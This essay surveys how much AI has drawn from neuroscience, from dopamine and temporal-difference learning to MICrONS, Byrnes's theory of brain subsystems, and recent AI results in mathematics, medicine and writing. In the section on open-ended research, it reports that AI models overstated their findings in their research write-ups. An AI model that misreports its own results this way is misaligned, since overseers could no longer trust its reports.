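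In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys showed that many dopamine neurons behave like this prediction error. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts the juice, they fire at the signal instead of at the juice. If the juice then doesn't come, their firing drops. In the equation, an unexpected reward of 1 gives an error of 1 − 0 = 1, a fully predicted one gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a missing one gives 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described this match between the neurons and the algorithm in 1997, about a decade after the algorithm appeared.

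Sutton and Barto did draw on psychology, especially on experiments in which animals learn that one event predicts another. Gershman doubts that even these experiments led them to temporal-difference learning. Their major 1981 paper on this kind of animal learning doesn't use the algorithm, while their 1990 work does, although the experimental results to be explained were largely the same. In between, they had worked out what problem a learner faces when rewards are delayed. This isn't conclusive, since people can take years to see what familiar results imply, but research on neurons clearly contributed very little.

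Experience replay has a similar history. A program learning a video game sees thousands of nearly identical frames in a row, and training on them in order can make it overwrite what it learned earlier. With experience replay, the program stores past moments and trains on a random selection. DeepMind used this in its 2013 Atari-playing system. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, describes that system as partly a digital echo of replay in the hippocampus, where neurons that fired as a rat ran along a track fire again while it rests. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known evidence of replay in sleeping rats.

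Neuroscience may still have influenced which existing methods DeepMind tried, since its co-founder Demis Hassabis had studied the hippocampus. Gershman recommends using neuroscience in roughly this way. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find something like it in the brain, the engineers have some reason to keep working on it. This is useful, but only once someone has invented the algorithm.

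### A $100 million test

Those cases are all old, and neuroscientists now have far better tools. The most direct modern test was MICrONS, the programme that produced the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. It was funded by IARPA, which pays for research for the US intelligence services. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported that three teams would study how that piece of brain computes and use the findings to improve machine learning. On an archived programme page, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, IARPA promised to "revolutionize machine learning". It wanted algorithms that could recognise an object from a few examples, as people can.

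According to IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022), the programme showed in mid-2019 that an algorithm informed by the brain could outperform the state of the art, and by its end had produced pattern-recognition algorithms that were more robust to noise. IARPA doesn't name the algorithms, but a likely candidate is the method in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019). IARPA funded that work, and several of the researchers were at Baylor College of Medicine, one of the programme's main contractors.

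Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 grey photographs while recording around 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. They then measured how similarly the neurons responded to each pair of photographs. Because neurons respond differently each time, they first trained a model to predict the responses and used its cleaner predictions instead. Finally they trained an image-recognition network to do two things at once, classify pictures and treat the same pairs of photographs as similar that the mice did. The training minimised

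$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \left[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{network}}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{mouse}})\right]^2$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong classifications. *S* is the similarity of a pair, from −1 to 1, and α here sets how much the mouse data count. The function arctanh stretches the ends of the scale, so that small differences matter more between very similar pictures. If the mouse similarity is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2, the values become 0.69 and 0.20, and the penalty is about 0.24 times α. Training on many such pairs, which is called neural regularisation, pushes the network towards grouping pictures as the mouse does.

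The network trained on mouse data correctly classified about 50% of pictures with the heaviest random noise, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. It did slightly worse than the ordinary network on clean pictures. Li and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to make a network misclassify a picture. The table gives the median size of the smallest change to a pixel that fooled each network, as a fraction of the full brightness range.

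| Training | Change needed to fool the network |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| With features from another artificial network | 0.0028 |
| With shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 |
| With mouse data | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training, a standard defence | 0.029 |

Shuffled mouse data, which no longer contain information about how a mouse sees, produced more than half of the improvement against attacks. Adversarial training, which teaches a network with examples of such attacks, was more than eight times as effective as the mouse data, although it needs more computing and protects less well against other kinds of attack. IARPA therefore can't have meant this measure when it referred to outperforming the state of the art. The gain against random noise is more impressive, because the shuffled data helped much less there.

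Monkey data gave a similar result. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify images and predict the responses of 458 monkey neurons at the same time. The network was more robust to 9 of 14 kinds of image distortion, mainly noise and blur, but not to simulated weather such as fog. In this case, shuffling the brain data removed the benefit.

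### Whether the mice were necessary

Researchers then tried to find out what the networks had learned from the animals. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on images that combined the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another. The network trained on mouse data relied more on the coarse shapes than an ordinary network did. Simply blurring pictures before they entered an ordinary network also protected it against noise and attacks. At least part of the benefit of the mouse data therefore came from making the network rely less on fine detail.

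Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, noticed that the mouse similarities closely matched a simple comparison of the pictures' pixels, with a correlation of 0.83. They kept the formula from 2019 but replaced the mouse similarities with a rule based only on pixels. With a typical threshold of 0.8, the rule counts a pair of pictures as alike if their pixel similarity is above 0.8, opposite if it is below −0.8, and unrelated if it is in between. Networks trained with this rule resisted noise and two kinds of attack about as well as those trained on mouse data. Both kinds of network failed against a third kind of attack.

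The recordings still deserve some credit, because Attias and colleagues started from a method that used them. But people no longer needed the recordings once they knew what the recordings did for the network.

Data from later stages of vision may be harder to replace. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports on networks trained to match activity in seven regions of the human visual system. Networks matched to later regions resisted adversarial attacks better. They also relied more on a middle range of detail that people need to recognise objects, and this reliance had a rank correlation of 0.98 with resistance to attacks. Yet training new networks to favour that range directly didn't improve resistance and sometimes reduced it, while favouring coarse detail helped only modestly. The human data therefore seem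 to contain something useful that nobody has yet identified.

None of this has changed how companies build AI, as far as the public record shows. Attias and colleagues say the method's need for brain recordings limits its practical use. In 2025 John Ngai, who directs brain research at the US National Institutes of Health, wrote in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* that the answer to whether studying the brain can improve AI was now "closer to 'yes'". But his only specific claim about AI was that the new findings on how the brain processes images will probably inform future models.

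MICrONS produced an impressive map of the brain's wiring but only a small improvement in machine vision, far less than IARPA had hoped for. But Li and colleagues used recordings of activity, not the wiring, and nobody yet knows whether the connectome itself contains a principle that engineers would find more useful.

### Measuring the influence

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so a measure of how much AI research as a whole draws on neuroscience would help. The available citation research mostly examines what neuroscience draws from AI. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) compares the fields cited by neuroscience papers that involve AI with those cited by other neuroscience papers. The papers involving AI drew heavily on computer science and engineering, and their citations to the mathematics of computational biology rose steeply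 between 1990 and 2019. Core neuroscience disciplines, which had strongly influenced this work since the 1970s, became less important to it. These findings fit Gershman's view that ideas mostly flow from AI to neuroscience, but they don't measure what AI researchers borrow.

Even a good count of citations in AI papers could mislead. An engineer may mention the brain in an introduction without having used any finding about it, or use an idea so familiar that nobody cites its source. Tracing whether one body of research has been used avoids some of these problems. Bi (2023), in *Cognition of time and thinkings beyond*, did this for experiments on how brains keep time, in which people or monkeys might hear two beeps and then reproduce the interval between them. Bi found that the results had hardly helped AI, although the topic was promising because speech, video and movement all unfold over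 time. Perhaps findings from such controlled tasks don't carry over to ordinary situations. This is one reviewer's judgement of one topic.

### The dispute over learning from brains

The best argument for studying brains is that they narrow the search for a design that works, and this holds whether or not AI has borrowed from them before. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) starts from the premise that there are a vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine and very few of them would work. The brain was the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, so it made sense to look for designs similar to it. The argument is weaker now because engineers have since found very capable designs that are quite unlike a brain, but it still applies to abilities that those designs lack.

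Zador, Richards and colleagues focus on such abilities in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whose 27 signatories include LeCun and several other leading AI researchers. They want engineers to build artificial animals that move through the world and handle objects as well as real ones do, since language and board games are recent additions to skills that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. They also call neuroscience "an important driver" of progress in AI. In the version published in 2023, they changed "important" to "essential", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the histories of temporal-difference learning and experience replay.

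Brains also look worth studying for their ability to learn from few examples. A language model trains on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Marblestone said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that why people need so much less data may be "the quadrillion-dollar question", and argued that neuroscientists need much better tools to answer it.

Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, took a very different view in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but eventually loses to general methods that can use more computing power. Chess researchers tried for years to encode what human masters know, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions. Speech and vision followed a similar course.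 Sutton concluded that engineers should build in the ability to discover things rather than what people have already discovered.

This is a strong argument against copying the brain's learned content or hand-building a module for each human skill. It is a much weaker argument against borrowing a learning rule, which is the kind of general method Sutton recommends. Convolutional networks give some support to both sides, because they build in one simple assumption about images, which engineers took loosely from the brain, and learn everything else from data.

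Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, has made one of the most ambitious attempts to borrow a general principle from the brain. He thinks that each of the cortex's many small columns learns its own models of whole objects by tracking where its input comes from as the body moves, and that the columns then vote on what they are perceiving. His Thousand Brains Project has built a system called Monty that works this way. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues reported that Monty could learn 77 household objects in a simulation by moving a sensor over them, and then recognise each object and its orientation. Monty learned with little computation and could add new objects without forgetting old ones. Both properties are useful, and the second is difficult for large networks to achieve. But recognising household objects is very far from human-level cognition, and neuroscientists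 such as Schierwagen doubt that columns are the repeated units the theory requires.

### Finding the learning rule first

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks engineers could build human-level AI from a partial account of the brain. They would need to understand the brain's learning algorithm but not what the brain has learned, which may remain opaque.

*Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, an essay Byrnes last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. He thinks it starts life producing useless output, like an untrained network, and becomes useful through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains evolved instincts and sends the rewards and other signals that determine what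 the rest of the brain learns. A squirrel and a person may have similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while the person's might reward gaining status.

The two parts even need separate visual systems. Mice run from a dark shape that grows overhead, because it may be a bird. Their genes can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because it's impossible to predict which cortical neurons will come to represent such a shape. So the brainstem has its own simple detector.

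Byrnes thinks researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer the brain's learning subsystem well enough to build AI within a decade or two, though it might take longer. He compares species to argue that learning is important. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and other regions that he thinks learn from scratch, makes up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 51% of a chicken's and 22% of a frog's. These figures suggest that flexible intelligence needs a lot of this tissue, but they don't show that the tissue starts out blank.

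Zador's work on inherited wiring is one reason to doubt that it does. Byrnes allows for some inherited structure. He expects the learning subsystem to have an inborn architecture, and he thinks a machine would also need a few things from the steering subsystem, probably curiosity, at least early on, and perhaps a tendency to attend to people and speech. Without these, it might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

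Another objection is that engineers may not need the brain's algorithm. Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to develop into general intelligence, and thinks AI researchers will eventually arrive at something closer to the brain's design. Marblestone, who admires his theory, notes in Asterisk that many AI researchers disagree and think large enough models could reach general intelligence without learning continuously or having an explicit model of the world. If they are right, engineers could ignore Byrnes's account even if it is good neuroscience.

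### Social motives might come later

Byrnes worries about which of the two subsystems researchers will understand first. He attributes compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness partly to social instincts in the steering subsystem, and doesn't think intelligence requires those instincts. His evidence is that some sociopaths understand the world, themselves and language well, although they seem to lack some of the usual instincts. An engineer who had only the learning algorithm could therefore build a capable machine and give it any reward that was easy to write down, such as increasing a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects machines with brain-like learning and quite inhuman motives to be the normal result unless people work to prevent it.

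Social instincts are also hard to work out, because the steering subsystem can't represent the things people care about. Suppose a scientist makes an embarrassing mistake in front of a colleague she admires. Her brainstem has no concept of a colleague, so something has to connect her learned understanding of the situation to an inborn reaction. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem by strengthening inputs that help the prediction and weakening the rest. A baby laughs when it detects slight danger in a safe setting, as in tickling. A circuit that learns to predict laughter could later respond to a joke, which involves no physical danger.

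Marblestone cites several findings that fit this theory. A large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send different signals to different parts of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. None of these findings shows that Thought Assessors exist. Marblestone thinks testing the details would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

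He also reverses Byrnes's emphasis: he thinks AI engineers have already largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that the brain's training signals are what they could still usefully learn from neuroscience. Both views give neuroscientists a reason to study the hypothalamus and brainstem now. For Byrnes, the aim would be to understand social motives before someone builds a brain-like machine without them.

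Nick Bostrom had raised a related worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), that work on brain emulation could lead to brain-inspired AI first. The scans, recordings and models needed for emulation would reveal some of the brain's principles along the way, and engineers could combine those principles with ordinary software before anyone had completed an emulation. An emulation of a decent person seems comparatively safe because it would start with that person's motives, whereas a brain-inspired machine might have neither a human's motives nor a design that its builders fully understood. Bostrom therefore doubted that speeding up work on emulation would make the future safer.

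MICrONS followed the order Bostrom described, though on a very small scale. Li and colleagues had a working network trained on mouse data six years before the consortium published its main results on the wiring, and nobody has yet emulated the cubic millimetre of brain the project mapped. The network was harmless and not especially useful. Bostrom's argument would matter much more if a partial map revealed the cortex's learning rule, which none has done so far.

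## What AI has achieved without an account of the brain

Engineers have built very capable machines without ever knowing the cortex's learning rule. The best known are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An account of the brain has proved unnecessary for every task that these machines do as well as people.

### How engineers train a language model

Engineers start with an enormous collection of text and split it into tokens. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program then calculates a penalty,

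$$L = -\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the passage begins "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is 1.61. The program uses backpropagation to adjust every weight slightly. If the probability of "Paris" later reaches 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.22. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help to predict text.

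A second stage makes the model useful. Engineers train it on examples of good answers, reward the answers people prefer, and use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the result.

Apart from the artificial neuron, little in this recipe came from brain science. Engineers first used attention heads, for instance, to improve machine translation. No step requires knowing how a brain stores a memory or puts a sentence together.

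The training text still came from human brains. A textbook proof records the result of somebody's thinking, and a model can learn from thousands of such results without any information about the neurons that produced them. Engineers therefore needed huge quantities of human writing, but no theory of how brains produce it.

### Programming, mathematics and medicine

The evaluator METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on a set of tasks and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

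$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. The model's success rate is one half when *t* equals *h*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

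A success rate of one half is too low for most jobs. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed four times in five only on tasks that take a person under seven hours. The horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

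AI models do less well on everyday work than on these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on other benchmarks to infer their METR-style horizons, the length of task they can complete with 80% success. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Unlike METR tasks, employees' requests often come without a clear goal or a way to check the answer.

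The results in mathematics are harder to discount. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. It concerns focusing waves, and implies that even very intense focusing can last only a short time. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026) reports that the models' proof covers every dimension and depends on a newly constructed differential equation. The proof also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a shape can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), OpenAI had a version in the proof-checking language Lean one day after the models found the proof. In the same announcement, OpenAI published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis.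 Hundreds of computer science papers had relied on this assumption about how hard a standard logic problem is to solve.

A system can succeed in mathematics without being designed only for mathematics. OpenAI obtained an earlier result in geometry with a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem.

Medicine needs a different mixture of abilities, since a doctor has to decide what to ask as well as what the answers mean. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which language models act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and order tests. Park (2026) gives the main results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

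| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases | 83% | 22% unaided, 36% with textbooks and web search |
| Emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

The doctors were generalists, and a hospital would normally pass the hardest cases to specialists or a team. Some of the published cases could also have been in the models' training text. This is less likely for the emergency cases, which came from hospital data. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not measure what happened to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients in Boston. Even with these reservations, a lead of 33 percentage points on ordinary emergencies is large.

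### Poems, stories and a false Bach

Machines began to produce convincing creative work long before anyone knew the brain's mechanism.

In 1997 a pianist at the University of Oregon played three pieces in the style of Bach. One was by Bach, one by the music theorist Steve Larson, and one by EMI, a program that the composer David Cope had written to recombine patterns from existing scores. The audience decided that Larson's piece was the computer's and that EMI's was the real Bach.

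Larger and better-controlled experiments followed with language models. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They used the first poems it produced, without selecting the best. Each of 1,634 people read five poems by one of the poets and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

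Another 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. They generally rated the machine's poems higher, but gave any poem lower ratings if the researchers told them a machine had written it. Porter and Machery think the imitations did well because they were easier to understand. Few of the readers knew much about poetry, and some seem to have mistaken difficult real poems for nonsense written by a machine.

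*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing and three leading AI models imitated passages by 50 award-winning authors. 28 expert readers and 131 ordinary readers compared the imitations in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writers' passages.

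The team then trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a later account of the experiment, reports that experts chose the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons before this extra training, but the machine's in 62% of comparisons afterward. Ordinary readers preferred the machine's writing both before and after it.

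Preference tests measure whether readers enjoy a short piece more than its rival. Neither experiment tested a whole novel, which has to sustain a plot and characters for hundreds of pages. Both also tested imitation, so they can't show whether a machine would have invented Emily Dickinson's style if she had never written. And a reader who judges one pair at a time won't notice if a machine keeps writing the same story. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better written and more enjoyable, but those stories were more alike.

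None of this refutes the forecast's claim about creative works, since a passage in an author's style is not one of the author's works. Machines can reproduce some existing books, but only by memorising them. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. No machine has recovered a book that its author never wrote down, and better imitation doesn't bring that closer, because several unwritten novels could fit an author's style equally well. But anyone who took the forecast to mean that machines would master everything about the mind except art was wrong, because machines learned to imitate art before they mastered the rest.

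### Research without an answer key

AI systems are weaker at tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where companies can reward correct answers automatically during training. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between programming and mathematics tasks and open-ended ones.

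Inventing a research method is a good test of open-ended ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's researchers chose a recent human-invented training technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. They asked AI models that had never seen the technique to invent something as good, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and the models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models, which already knew of the technique, did better but did not fully solve the task.

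The score depends on a single invention, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match a particular successful paper in a few days. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a broader standard. They gave AI agents six days to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, so the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively when a design had flaws, and struggled to abandon dead ends. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes that tests with checkable answers miss much of what research involves.

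Two papers are a small sample, and later models have improved. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of the evaluations useful. Yet METR now calls models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

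AI can speed up research despite weak research judgement. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. If they are right, AI systems could be looking for whatever AI still needs to reach human-level cognition almost twenty years before the twenty-year deadline for an account of the brain.

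That is a lot to conclude from one estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A company can also double its pace by having machines do the engineering while people still choose the questions. That would fit what Kirgis and colleagues found, since replacing the people requires the judgement that the agents lacked.

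### Words, sights and electricity

Models also need far more text than people do. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on that amount. The leading American companies don't publish how much text they use, but the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. A token averages roughly three quarters of an English word, which gives

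$$\frac{36 \text{ trillion} \times 0.75}{100 \text{ million}} = 270{,}000.$$

At a child's rate, hearing that much language would take about 3.5 million years.

The comparison is unfair in several ways. Qwen3 learned 119 languages and dialects, programming and a great deal of science, which no thirteen-year-old has done. A child also begins with wiring shaped by evolution, while a model begins with random weights. And children learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. By those estimates, the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data, close to the 144 terabytes that Qwen3's training text would fill at four bytes per token.

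LeCun's figure shows that a child isn't short of data, but it probably overstates how much the extra data help. Most of what reaches the eye barely changes from one second to the next, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason. So the gap in words needs another explanation as well.

Engineers have closed part of the gap between how much language AI models and people need to learn from. In the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, the best models trained on 100 million words outscored some models trained on trillions. The tests covered grammar and fairly simple language understanding, not harder subjects such as medicine or research mathematics. The winners modified an existing type of language model and used no new findings about the brain.

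The energy comparison changes depending on whether it covers learning or use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so over twenty years it consumes

$$20 \text{ W} \times 175{,}200 \text{ hours} \approx 3.5 \text{ megawatt-hours}.$$

Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That is about 21,600 megawatt-hours without counting cooling, or roughly 6,000 times what a brain uses in twenty years. But Meta can run any number of copies of a model after training it once, while every person has to grow up separately. Divided among a million users, the training energy is about 22 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in a month and a half.

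| | Person | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million by age thirteen | About 27 trillion (Qwen3) |
| Data, including sight | 115 terabytes by age four | 144 terabytes of text (Qwen3) |
| Energy to grow up or train | 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years | 21,600 megawatt-hours (Llama 3.1) |
| Energy to answer | 0.33 watt-hours per minute of thought | 0.24 watt-hours per typical text request (Gemini) |

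The last figure is Google's, from 2025. A brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds, so a model that writes a decent letter from one request may use less energy than a person who spends half an hour on it. Tasks that take a model hours use far more energy, and nobody has published a good comparison for those.

### Which gaps brain science might close

The gap between brains and AI that neuroscientists understand best is energy use. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, while a graphics chip must repeatedly fetch weights from memory. Most neurons are also inactive at any given moment. Engineers have known this for decades and have built chips on the same principles, including Intel's Loihi 2, but developers still train the leading models on graphics chips. A full account of the brain might show engineers how to make a large network learn well on brain-like hardware.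 That would make AI cheaper, but a machine could reach human-level cognition without being as energy-efficient as the brain.

The gap in data matters more for what machines can do, because some skills have no trillion-word record to learn from. Few people have ever worked on any given new research question, most of their false starts go unpublished, and it may take years to learn whether an idea is good. Yet a graduate student can develop decent judgement from a handful of projects and a good supervisor. If neuroscientists discovered how people learn this from so few examples, engineers would gain knowledge they now lack. The explanation could be the brain's learning rule, or the internal rewards that Byrnes and Marblestone want neuroscientists to study, such as the feeling that an idea is worth pursuing before anyone can check it.

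Engineers may give models good judgement about research before anyone has an account of the brain. Models improved at designing evaluations without any help from brain science. Engineers could hire experts to grade open-ended work, or let models run many more projects of their own and learn from the results. But nobody has shown that these methods will produce good judgement as reliably as automatic checking produced skill at mathematics, so this is where an account of the brain would be most likely to help.
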